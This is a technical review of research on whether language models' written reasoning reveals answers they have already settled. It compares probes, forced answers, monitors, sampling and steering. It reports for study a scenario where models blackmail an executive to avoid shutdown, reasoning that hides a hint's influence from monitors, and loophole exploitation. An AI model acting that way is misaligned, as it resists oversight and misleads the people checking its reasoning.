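The probe and the forced answer can draw on knowledge stored in the model, while the monitor is told not to use its own knowledge of the question. This difference could account for much of the early gap on MMLU. Any model that can answer from memory will therefore show a gap before it writes anything, however openly it reasons afterwards. Since the performativity rate is close to this starting gap, the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond may largely reflect how often a model can answer each set's questions without reasoning. A second monitor that is allowed to solve the question would show how much of the probe's lead comes from knowledge shared by the monitor and the model being tested.

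The gap is wider because the monitor can reply "N/A", while the probe has to name a letter. With no reasoning to read, the monitor should always reply "N/A", so its accuracy would start at zero if that reply counted as wrong. On GPQA-Diamond its accuracy started near chance, so either it often named a letter anyway or "N/A" was given the same credit as a random guess.

Average accuracy also doesn't show what happens in individual traces. If the probe is right 75% of the time at the start, the answer may have been fixed from the outset in three quarters of the traces, or it may have changed in many of them before returning to the first answer. Boppana and colleagues give a better figure in their analysis of backtracking, which counts a trace as high-confidence if the probe assigns the final answer at least 90% probability at the start of the reasoning and never falls below that. On MMLU, 215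 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces (41%) and 124 of 514 GPT-OSS traces (24%) met this criterion.

These traces are the best candidates for performative reasoning, but they are a minority for both models. The criterion is strict, since one dip to 89% excludes a trace. GPT-OSS has a slightly higher performativity rate than DeepSeek-R1 but far fewer high-confidence traces. Still, caution alone can't explain the gap for DeepSeek-R1, because a probe that output a letter only when it was at least 90% confident would have been right at the start in at least 41% of traces.

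Dalton objects to the paper by name, arguing that an answer the probe can decode early may not be the one the model's output favours at that point, and that further reasoning may change which answer it favours. The forced answers largely answer the first objection on MMLU, since the model's output often favoured the final answer early. The second remains open because the curves don't show how many early matches lasted. It also looks less likely, after Han and colleagues' result on MMLU with Qwen3-8B, that the probe was only detecting an answer the model was about to mention.

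The later part of the gap would be better evidence that the text doesn't reveal an answer the model has already reached, because the monitor has some text to read by then. But this gap closed faster for DeepSeek-R1 than for the smaller models. In many traces, the text soon indicated the answer, though what the model wrote afterwards may have been unnecessary.

Boppana and colleagues attribute late disclosure to training, which mainly rewards correct answers and so does little to encourage these models to be brief or to state their conclusions promptly. In their web post, they add that they don't mean "performative" to imply deception.

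### Does backtracking mark real doubt?

A trace often contains phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". If the model wrote these while its answer was already firm, they would be good examples of performative reasoning. To find out, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label three kinds of inflection point: backtracking, where the model corrects itself; realisation, where it has a new insight; and reconsideration, where it questions earlier reasoning. They then compared the number of inflections per step in high-confidence traces and in all other traces on MMLU:

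| Inflection | DeepSeek-R1, high confidence | DeepSeek-R1, others | GPT-OSS, high confidence | GPT-OSS, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflections were about twice as common in the less confident traces. The paper's abstract makes a much stronger claim, that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that about 28% of all steps came from high-confidence traces. Those traces then contained about

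$$\frac{0.28\times0.020}{0.038}\approx15\%$$

of the inflections. The other traces had 85% of the inflections, but they also had 72% of the steps. That is a real difference, but a long way from "almost exclusively".

The comparison also fails to isolate shifts in belief, because a trace in which the probe stays at 80% throughout belongs to the less confident group. Harder questions could produce both lower confidence and more backtracking even if no "Wait" coincided with a change of mind. The labelling may have removed some of the evidence too. The team told Gemini to flag only genuine changes of course, so a "Wait" followed by no change might never have counted as an inflection.

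Boppana and colleagues tested the timing separately. They looked for a change of 20% in the probe's highest probability between consecutive steps, then checked whether an inflection followed within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift as in windows without one. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, the figures were 59% after a shift and 35% without one. Neither pattern held on GPQA-Diamond, and the GPT-OSS pattern reversed there. They also tested whether shifts followed inflections and found little effect for DeepSeek-R1 and some for GPT-OSS, though the results changed with the size of the window and of the shift.

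Even the positive results on MMLU may not show that inflections tend to follow shifts. Uncertain traces probably contain more of both, so a window after a shift is more likely to come from a trace with many inflections. Comparing windows within the same trace would remove this problem. The team concludes that inflections don't reliably coincide with shifts in confidence, which is a fair reading of its data but a considerably weaker claim than the one in the abstract.

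### Stopping on the probe's confidence

The team also used the probe for early exit. The reasoning stops as soon as the probe's highest letter probability reaches a threshold, and that letter becomes the answer. The reported savings vary between the abstract, the main text and the web post:

| Where reported | Model and questions | Threshold | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
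| Abstract | MMLU | not given | up to 80% | "similar" |
| Abstract | GPQA-Diamond | not given | up to 30% | "similar" |
| Main text | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 95% | 68% | 97% |
| Main text | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 80% | 50% | 97% |
| Web post | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 95% | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| Web post | GPT-OSS, MMLU | not given | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| Web post | GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | not given | 26.1% | 98.2% |

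The two DeepSeek-R1 figures for GPQA-Diamond differ because they use different thresholds, and the abstract's 80% may come from a lower threshold on MMLU. The 80% is hard to use without its threshold and exact accuracy, so the 68% is safer to quote.

The accuracies are relative to the original accuracy, so keeping 97% of an accuracy of 90% means falling to 87.3%, a loss of 2.7 points. The apparent gain on GPQA-Diamond, to 100.8%, is only one more correct answer if DeepSeek-R1 originally answered about 125 of the 157 questions correctly.

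The savings are large, but they don't establish that the model had decided when the probe stopped it. The test compares the probe's letter with the answer key, not with the answer the model would have given if it had continued.

### A comparison without a trained probe

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared an internal signal with the written text in nine open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of reasoning problems. (They are not the Li and colleagues who tested early exit.) For the internal signal they used the logit lens, which needs no training. A model normally turns its last layer's vector into token scores by normalising it and multiplying it by a matrix $W$, called the unembedding matrix. The lens does the same with the vector $h^{(\ell)}$ from an earlier layer $\ell$:

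$$p^{(\ell)}=\text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

The result is a rough estimate of what the model would write next if its calculation ended at that layer. At the end of each reasoning step, Li and colleagues recorded the probability of the correct answer's token and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. A program also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text of the trace so far. The two signals agree at a step if both are positive or both are negative.

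On average, they agreed on 61.9% of steps, only about 12 percentage points more than the 50% expected from two unrelated signals that are each positive half the time. The figure is also slightly uncertain. For eight of the nine models, the paper's results by problem set average about 63%, but its threshold check on the same models gives about 56%, so the two calculations must differ somehow.

Both signals test for the correct answer, not the answer the model settles on. Suppose a model settles on a wrong answer at step 1 and doesn't state it until the end. If the correct answer never comes up, both signals stay negative throughout and the trace counts as perfect agreement. This could matter a lot on GPQA-Diamond, where agreement was 70% to 81%. In a separate test on 40 GPQA-Diamond questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered none correctly at first, so its 78% agreement on the benchmark may consist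 largely of steps where both signals were negative.

A string search can find the correct answer in a trace that has only copied out the options, an error that the instructions to Boppana and colleagues' monitor were meant to prevent. On MMLU-Pro, the answer generally appeared in the text before the lens detected it, the reverse of what Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU. Agreement on MMLU-Pro was about 90% for four models and 13% to 25% for the other five. It was 19% for Qwen2.5-14B but about 90% for both the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. I suspect that differences in how the models format their answers explain this better than differences in when they decide.

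### Steps after the answer has stabilised

Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 disagreements between the two signals into five overlapping types. The largest type, at 58.0%, is "confabulated steps", in which the model supposedly keeps writing after its answer has stabilised. But a step gets this label if the signals disagree and the probability of the correct answer changes by less than 0.02, and that probability may be stable because it is low. If the text has already mentioned the correct answer and the lens stays near zero, the step counts as confabulated even though the lens never detected a commitment. An estimated 85.4% of these steps came from traces that did not meet the paper's criterion for early commitment, which is that the lens leads the text by at least two steps.

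A follow-up on 314 traces found higher probabilities, averaging 0.851, so some of the steps fit the description. In those traces the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the model wasn't really checking anything. But they had selected steps where the probability hardly moved, which nearly guarantees that result. If a check had changed the answer, they would have put the step in another category.

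Replacing the text gives better evidence. In 1,733 traces, the team overwrote one confabulated step with text from another trace and had the model answer again. Accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero, while overwriting a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. The confabulated steps therefore mattered less than the others, but replacing any one step had little effect when the rest of the trace stayed in place.

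The team also cut traces short, and accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they stopped at a confabulated step than at a random step in the same trace. However, for each trace they had picked the confabulated step where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability, so the higher accuracy isn't surprising. The advantage over stopping at a neighbouring step was 2.8 points, and it disappeared on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. On the harder problems, at least, stopping early may have removed useful reasoning.

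### How independent the checks are

Li and colleagues checked the lens in three ways. One was to compare it with Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a separate run of the model to see what the model then produces. The two methods gave the same result on about 75% of 8,864 steps, and in nearly all the other steps Patchscopes detected the answer and the lens did not. Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is conservative and that true agreement with the text is at least as high as the 61.9% they report. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow. A commitment that the lens misses creates a false disagreement if the text has already given the answer, but hides a real one if it hasn't. True agreement could therefore be higher or lower than 61.9%.

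The tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction for each layer, matched the ordinary lens on at least 99.2% of steps. Both apply the same unembedding matrix to the same activations and track the same token, so the tuned lens would repeat most of the ordinary lens's mistakes. It is useful for checking whether the ordinary lens is too simple, but it isn't an independent measure of commitment.

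The third check changed the activations. If $\hat d$ is the direction of the correct answer's token, the team replaced $h$ with

$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

With $\alpha=1$, this removes the part of $h$ that points towards the answer. The team also tried 3, 5 and 10, which reverse that part and make it up to nine times as large, and reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. The effect was largest in the 32-billion-parameter distilled model on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles, where 11 of 20 answers (55%) switched between right and wrong. In some published examples, the model's output degenerated into repeated word fragments, and a model that can no longer write sentences will usually get the question wrong. Pushing equally hard in a random direction, as Cox and colleagues did, would show how much of the effect was general damage.

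All three checks concern the lens and the correct answer's token. None of them tests the search for the answer in the text, which the 61.9% also depends on.

ProsQA shows why that token can be a poor guide. Models almost never solved its puzzles without reasoning but solved over 94% with it. Yet in one published trace, the lens gave the correct answer more than 80% probability from the first step. It's hard to see how a model could already have an answer it can't give when asked. The puzzles use invented words such as "impus" and "wumpus", so the lens may have detected a fragment that several possible answers share. ProsQA also accounts for the paper's finding that reasoning helps most where agreement with the text is lowest. Across 35 combinations of model and problem set, the correlation between benefit and agreement was −0.42, but without ProsQA it was +0.09.

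### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues attribute performative reasoning mainly to easy questions. Scalena and colleagues report that the position of the commitment boundary depends more on the model family than on difficulty. Li and colleagues also point to the questions, since agreement varied widely between their problem sets and a test on four models from different families found no significant effect of the model. Given the doubts about the study's two signals, the variation between sets may partly reflect answer formats.

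The performativity rates are evidence for both views. DeepSeek-R1's rate falls by 0.405 from MMLU to GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS's falls by 0.208. The two models differ by only 0.018 on MMLU but by 0.215 on GPQA-Diamond, about as much as GPT-OSS's rate differs between the two question sets. Two models and two question sets are too few to rank the causes.

The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Scalena and colleagues excluded the traces where the model was right without reasoning, and those traces make reasoning on MMLU look so performative. They also suggest that more complex tasks may produce less performative reasoning. Difficulty may largely determine whether a model needs to reason at all, while the model family determines how long it keeps writing after it has an answer. Scalena and colleagues could test this by adding the traces they dropped and measuring the boundary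 again for each model.

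## Outside checks by sampling, known decision times and intervention

A probe, a forced answer and a monitor can all indicate the same answer before the model has decided on it, because all three may detect an answer that the model favours only temporarily. In the Python trace, for example, the probe gave B a high probability before the model corrected itself, and a forced answer at that moment might well have been B too. Agreement between the methods therefore doesn't show that the model has decided. Researchers can check the methods by letting the model finish its reasoning many times, by using tasks where they know when the answer became fixed, or by changing the activations to see whether the answer changes.

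### Letting the model finish many times

Sampled continuations directly measure whether an answer is settled. If $m$ of $n$ continuations from a prefix end in C, the estimated share and its standard error are

$$\hat s=\frac{m}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the true share. With 50 continuations and a true share of 0.9, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/50}\approx0.042$. Most estimates will then fall between 0.82 and 0.98, a range too wide to tell 90% from 95%.

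These errors can badly distort a decision time. Suppose a study calls an answer settled if at least 95% of 50 continuations agree, which means at least 48. A prefix with a true share of 90% passes about 11% of the time, and one with a true share of 97% fails about 19% of the time. The definition also requires the share to stay high at every later step. If the true share stays at 97% for 20 steps, the probability that all 20 estimates pass is only $0.81^{20}$, or about 1.5%. Applying the rule literally to noisy estimates would therefore nearly always put the decision too late.

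Showing that an answer isn't settled takes far fewer samples than showing that it is. If 60% of continuations end in C, the chance that ten in a row all end in C is about 0.6%, so ten samples will usually reveal the uncertainty. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is above 95% takes 59 continuations that all agree, since $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$.

The share also depends on the temperature. In the earlier example, where the answer turned on whether the model wrote "so" (0.7) or "however" (0.3), a temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them, which raises the share for C from 70% to

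$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}\approx84\%$$

An answer can be settled at one temperature and open at another, so the continuations should use the same settings as the original trace.

### Forks and noise

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues applied this idea to single tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They took a response from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, listed the likely alternatives at each token, and had the model continue several times from each one. They then weighted the final answers by their probabilities to get an outcome distribution for every position in the response. The method needs the next-token probabilities but not the model's weights, so it also works on some closed models.

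For one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34, where the distribution of outcomes shifted abruptly to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some of these abrupt shifts, or forks, occurred at punctuation marks. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that forks in such unexpected places would mean the model is in effect deciding its final response as it writes, rather than planning it.

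They looked for forks by measuring how far the distribution had moved from its starting point and finding sudden changes in that distance. This method can miss a change of answer. If the model starts evenly split between A and B, certainty in A and certainty in B are equally far from the start, so a sudden switch from one to the other leaves the distance unchanged.

With few samples, noise can look like a fork. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied this with 100 MMLU questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, one of them a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They drew 200 continuations for each likely next token, at every token for the ordinary model and every sentence for the reasoning model, which produced 1.77 billion tokens in total. When they drew 1,000 continuations on a few questions, the curves became smooth almost everywhere and changed sharply only at a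 few forks. So most of the jitter in curves based on few samples is noise, and it shrank almost exactly as predicted, in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

This pattern makes it possible to use fewer samples. Bigelow and colleagues fit a model that splits the trace at likely forks and pools the answers from neighbouring positions between them. For the reasoning model, 30 samples per sentence with this smoothing were about as accurate as 93 without it. But the benefit disappeared near large forks, the positions that matter most for dating a decision, and at the largest ones smoothing did slightly worse than the raw data.

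Checking fewer positions can miss a fork. Near forks in the ordinary model's text, the misplaced probability rose from 6.7% with a check every 4 tokens to 15.9% with a check every 16. Wider gaps barely increased it further.

### The cost of one trace

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, sampled 100 continuations from each sentence of traces by the 14-billion distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. These traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces, the average continuation has 2,104 tokens. Assuming that a forced answer takes 10 tokens, the model has to write:

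| Method | Runs per sentence | Tokens per run | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 1 | 10 | 1,440 |
| Forced answer, repeated | 100 | 10 | 144,000 |
| Sampled continuations | 50 | 2,104 | 15.1 million |
| Sampled continuations | 100 | 2,104 | 30.3 million |

With 50 continuations per sentence, sampling takes about 10,500 times as many tokens as a single forced answer per sentence. Part of the difference arises because sampling needs many runs. On a multiple-choice question, each continuation gives only one final letter, whereas one forced answer gives the probabilities of all four. The table leaves out the computation needed to read the prefixes, which software can reduce by storing the model's calculations for text it has already read.

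In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call the amount of computation required the main limitation of their approach and consider it more suitable for offline analysis than for live monitoring. A researcher who only needs to check another method's decision time can use far fewer tokens. Sampling ten continuations from each of ten positions takes about 210,000 tokens per trace. This is enough to find most positions where the answer is clearly open, and the researcher can then use the remaining tokens to sample from positions around the largest changes.

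### Sampled continuations compared with forced answers

Bogdan and colleagues also compared forced answering with sampling. At every sentence, they forced an answer 100 times and measured how much the sentence changed the distribution of answers, and they did the same with full continuations. Sentences that carried out calculations had the largest effect under forced answering, while those that set out a plan or expressed doubt had the largest effect under sampling.

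This is probably because a plan can make most continuations carry out the calculation and reach its result. The sampled share then changes at the plan, while a forced answer can change only when the model has done enough of the calculation to produce the result.

In one trace, the model was asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, overlooking that the first 6 needs only three binary digits. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, and the share of continuations ending in the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. The model didn't work out 19 until sentences 34 to 41. Forced answers didn't reveal the importance of sentence 13 because the model had by then chosen a better method but hadn't yet used it.

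Forced answering can therefore date a decision much later than sampling does. It can also date a decision too early, because of the placeholder answers that Mo and colleagues found, so the time it gives is neither a lower nor an upper bound on when the answer settled.

The comparison covers only ten problems. Bogdan and colleagues chose ones the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, so none of the answers could have been settled at the start. The comparison is also about which sentences matter most, and doesn't give a decision time from each method for the same trace. Bogdan and colleagues do use sampling to decide when a model has converged, requiring more than 98% of continuations to agree. With 100 samples, at least 99 must agree, which would happen only about 4% of the time if the true share were 95%.

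Sampling can also test whether a particular idea in the trace affected the outcome. A model may write a deleted sentence again later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. They used an invented office scenario in which models often blackmail an executive who plans to shut them down. Removing sentences about self-preservation took roughly one to four attempts and hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Planning sentences were harder to remove and had more effect. This is a stronger test of a supposedly performative step than Li and colleagues' replacement of a single step, which let the same idea reappear elsewhere.

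### Whether activations predict the spread

A probe that could predict the share of continuations ending in each answer would make most of this sampling unnecessary. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that activations partway through a trace contain much information about how likely each future behaviour is. It uses resampling to find the step at which a model converges on one behaviour. The predictive features differ from those researchers usually use to change a model's behaviour.

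In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used forking paths analysis to estimate how uncertain the outcome was at different tokens, and trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution. They found that models were easier to influence through their activations at tokens where the outcome was more uncertain. This suggests that the activations reflect the uncertainty, but a model almost evenly split between outcomes would be easy to influence even if its activations did not represent the alternatives.

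A probe might also predict alternatives that the model isn't using. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives three possible reasons why a hidden state might reveal valid paths not taken. The state may encode facts about the task, the model may have computed where those paths lead, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the paths.

A useful test would compare prefixes that have the same most common answer but produce it at different rates, since even a well-calibrated probe can give that answer the same probability for both.

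### Questions with a leaked answer

Leaked hints are attractive for testing methods because a model given the answer in its prompt might decide before it starts reasoning. But a hint doesn't guarantee an early decision. Macar and colleagues note that more than 80% of hints in earlier work failed to change the model's response.

They looked for MMLU questions on which a hint, a professor's supposed opinion, made the 14-billion-parameter distilled model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 such questions, they picked one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the trace, and sampled 100 continuations. As they kept more sentences, the share of continuations ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence causing most of the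 rise.

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and argue that the model was reasoning with a bias instead of inventing support for a fixed answer. The gradual rise shows that the written text carried some of the hint's effect. But it doesn't show when the hinted model decided, because every continuation came from a prompt without the hint. The model might have been almost certain to give the hinted answer from the start and still have written text that only gradually made an unhinted copy more likely to give it. Sampling from the same prefixes with the hint left in would distinguish an early decision from a gradual one.

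To get a set of early decisions, a researcher could keep only questions where at least 95% of traces follow the hint and few give that answer without it. The share at the start would then be at least 0.95, and it would rarely fall far afterwards:

$$P(\text{share ever falls to } 0.5 \text{ or below})\le\frac{1-0.95}{1-0.5}=10\%$$

If more than 10% of traces reached a prefix from which at least half of the continuations ended in another answer, more than 5% of all traces would end in another answer, which would contradict the starting share of at most 5%.

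On these questions, a good probe should detect the hinted answer before the reasoning starts. A monitor may detect it much later if the text doesn't mention the hint, and that delay would directly measure what the text leaves out. Forced answers should also match the hinted answer early, unless being forced to answer makes the model ignore the hint.

A loophole in the scoring could serve the same purpose. If the scoring program accepts a certain wrong answer and the model has learned to exploit this, forced answers should pass very early in the trace. They would also pass early on easy questions, so each question needs a matching version without the loophole.

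### Facts that arrive late

The opposite test uses a task where an early decision is impossible. In this invented example, a model reasons about an unknown liquid, and after step 20 the researcher inserts a test result that makes either B or C correct. A coin toss determines the result. Suppose that the model gives B whenever it has to answer before seeing the result, and that it always follows the result afterwards:

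| | Result supports B | Result supports C |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer up to step 20 | B | B |
| Forced answer from step 21 | B | C |
| First match with the final answer that lasts | Step 0 | Step 21 |
| Continuations from step 20 ending in the final answer | 50% | 50% |
| Earliest step at which the answer can be settled | Step 21 | Step 21 |

The forced answers give the wrong decision time in the half of the traces where the model's default guess matches the coin toss. Sampled continuations avoid this mistake if the researcher tosses the coin again for each one. Reusing the original result would make the answer look settled from the start.

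The two versions of a trace are identical up to step 20, so a probe must give the same prediction in both and can be right only half the time. If a probe trained on ordinary traces is 90% confident in B at step 15, its prediction reflects a preference or a feature of the question, not the outcome. A monitor should reply "N/A" until the result arrives. The share of traces in which a method indicates a decision before step 21 is its rate of false early decisions. This rate can't be measured on ordinary questions because nobody knows the correct decision time.

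### Steering before the reasoning

Neither sampling nor known decision times can show whether the information a probe reads affects the answer. For that, researchers use steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. Cox and colleagues built their vector from the activations at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged these activations over questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

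$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}},\qquad \tilde h=h+\alpha w$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector in the chosen layer and $\alpha$ is the strength, which they varied from 2 to 20 in both directions. They randomised whether "yes" was option A or B, so the vector couldn't simply represent a letter. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to $w$.

The control is important because a damaged model may start to guess, and guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task changes half the answers. The random vectors pushed the flip rate towards 50% in many cases. Steering along $w$ always changed more answers than the control, most clearly in the two largest of the five instruction-following models. Another version of the paper, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, reports a flip rate of over 50%, which means little without the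 control.

The steered models often produced reasoning to fit the new answer. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to defend an implausible sentence about sport. In others, it stated correct facts and then drew the wrong conclusion. Cox and colleagues argue that such coherent mistakes show the model hadn't just broken down. But in a random sample of 200 labelled traces, drawn to check their judge's consistency, the judge had labelled 108 as having both false statements and a conclusion that doesn't follow. Such traces became more common at higher steering strengths, so general damage may still explain many of the flips.

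Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the same approach to two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to choose whether to call a software tool. They computed the difference between the average activations before tool calls and before other responses, again at the last token before the reasoning. For each direction, they tested 100 examples that they had not used to build the vector or train the probes. At the highest strength, with reasoning switched on, the decision flipped this often:

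| Model | Question set | From tool call to no call | From no call to tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, so its lower end doesn't come from these settings. The difference between GLM's two rows is also hard to interpret, because the strength was 30 on BFCL and 12 on When2Call.

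In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool was a volume control. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and did so. Two language models compared the steered and unsteered responses, and they often agreed that the steered model had invented facts or intentions to justify a new tool call.

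As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues used a vector from an unrelated task, deciding whether statements in logic puzzles were true. It flipped no decisions, which is strong evidence that the effect depended on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model.

Their evidence that the decision exists before the reasoning is weaker. Before the first reasoning token, linear probes predicted the tool choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both question sets. But the BFCL examples came from two collections, one of straightforward tool requests and one where the available tools never fit the request. A probe could predict most decisions by telling the two collections apart, as in *Why2Speak*. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUC also dropped, then recovered. Predictions from before the reasoning matched those at its end more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning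 may still have changed a fair number of decisions.

### Why a flip doesn't show that the answer was settled

A successful flip shows that changing the activations can change the answer. It doesn't show whether the answer was already settled, because that depends on how the answer would have varied without the change.

An undecided model may even be easier to flip. In this invented comparison, a researcher samples 100 continuations from the start of two questions, with and without a steering vector:

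| | Ending in C, unsteered | Ending in C, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 98 | 93 |
| Question 2 | 60 | 15 |

Steering has a much larger effect on the second question, whose answer was never settled. Similarly, Zur and colleagues found that models tended to be easier to steer when their answers were more uncertain. A high flip rate could therefore mean that the reasoning still had plenty of influence over the outcome.

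Some flips could also happen without steering. If 60% of a prompt's traces end in a tool call, rerunning one of those without steering will give a different decision 40% of the time. The unrelated vector's 0% flip rate suggests that such chance changes were rare in Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiment, either because the decisions were very stable or because the software allowed little random variation.

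The size of the push makes the results harder to interpret, because a strong enough push might overturn an answer that nearly every ordinary continuation would have reached. A strength of 1 moves the average "no" activation to the average "yes" activation. The highest strengths in these experiments were 12 to 30 times that distance. At a strength of 4, steering prevented only 10% of Qwen3-4B's tool calls on When2Call and induced a call in 16% of the cases where the model would not have made one.

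Both teams also kept adding the vector throughout the response. Stopping the addition before the answer phrase, as Cox and colleagues suggest, would rule out a direct effect on the final words, but the vector could still bias each step of the reasoning. To test for a decision made before the reasoning, researchers should add the vector only to tokens that come before the reasoning starts.

Failure to flip an answer is just as hard to interpret. On the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, Cox and colleagues could predict answers about anachronisms with an AUC above 0.9 before the reasoning began, but steering flipped barely more of them than the control did. The steering direction may correlate with the answer without causing it, or the model may work the answer out again from the question as it reasons. Han and colleagues' unsuccessful steering tests and Li and colleagues' removal of an answer direction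 don't settle which explanation is right either.

Changes to the text have a similar problem. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns into the traces of models heading towards blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on average. Sentences with the same intended meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Models often ignored or quickly corrected text that didn't fit. An answer that stays the same after outside edits, such as the altered numbers around the commitment boundary, may therefore still change in response to a sentence the model could have written itself.

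A better experiment would combine steering with sampling. The researcher would sample many continuations with and without a steering vector of natural size (a strength of 1 or less), added only before the reasoning. The share of unsteered continuations that reach the same answer would show whether the answer was already settled, and the change in that share under steering would show how much the early activations influenced it.

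## Cross-checking the three methods step by step

Sampling continuations at every step of every trace costs too much for most studies. The three cheaper methods can show where further tests are worth the money, because their disagreements have different likely causes. At any prefix, each method either names the model's final answer or doesn't, which gives eight patterns:

| Probe | Forced answer | Monitor | Likely readings | Test that separates them |
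|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | A settled answer, or a favourite the model could still drop | Sampled continuations |
| yes | yes | no | An unstated decision, or an answer predictable from the question | Text-only baseline |
| yes | no | yes | A stray answer caused by the interruption, or an answer the model can't give yet | Second wording of the demand |
| yes | no | no | Early information about the final answer, or an imminent mention of that option | Next-mention probe at the same position |
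| no | yes | yes | A settled answer the probe missed, or a lean the probe rightly discounted | Sampled continuations |
| no | yes | no | A real answer the probe missed, or a placeholder that happens to match | Second wording of the demand |
| no | no | yes | A hint in the text, or a monitor that solved the question itself | Monitor with an empty prefix |
| no | no | no | An open question, or an answer the model will reliably work out later | Sampled continuations |

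Researchers can fill in the table only after the trace has ended, since nobody knows the final answer before then. When a method doesn't give the final answer, they should also record what it gave instead. If all three methods give B in a trace that ends in C, the model probably favoured B for a while. If the probe gives A, the forced answer is D and the monitor gives "N/A", the results would not support a similar conclusion.

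Each test distinguishes only between the two interpretations beside it. If a text-only baseline also predicts the answer, we learn little about this particular model from the probe's success. The model's answer may still have been settled from the start, but only sampled continuations can show whether it was.

### The procedure in order

1. Take the model's own final answer as the target, right or wrong.
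2. Split the data by question.
3. Fix every threshold before looking at the test results.
4. Run the probe's controls, including a planted signal and a text-only baseline.
5. Force answers with at least two wordings.
6. Run the monitor with both a strict and a lenient instruction.
7. Sample continuations on a subset of traces that includes disagreements.
8. Report a decision time for each trace and method, with early-fire, miss and delay rates.

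Mo and colleagues split their problems into training (60%), development (20%) and test (20%) sets. They looked at the test results once, after fixing every rule, and added new random seeds and two models they had not used for selection. The trade-off between accuracy and savings was almost the same on the test problems as on the development problems (a correlation of 0.98), so the failure of the agreement rules was not specific to the problems used for selection.

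Han and colleagues wrote down in advance what would count as a separation between the next mention and the final answer. Among other conditions, the next-mention probe had to beat its null by at least 15 points, the emission gap had to be at least 10 points, and the comparison needed at least 150 problems. They kept a time-stamped record of later changes, but it isn't public, so they call the analysis pre-specified instead of preregistered.

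Each wording of the forced-answer prompt needs its own check on a case where the correct result is known. For example, every wording should produce the final answer at the end of the trace. After rewording a question to an activation oracle, Jo also concluded that a negative result can't be interpreted without such a check.

The monitor's strictness can matter as much as the model's behaviour. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three text classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning traces. In each trace, one of 12 open-weight models had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint, and the classifier had to say whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces. The same search, backed by a panel of three language models, found one in 82.6%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge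 whether the hint was a reason for the answer and not just a passing mention, found one in 69.7%. (Young's figures for the phrase search by type of hint average about 82%, which doesn't fit the 74.4%, so the comparison between the panel and Sonnet is safer.)

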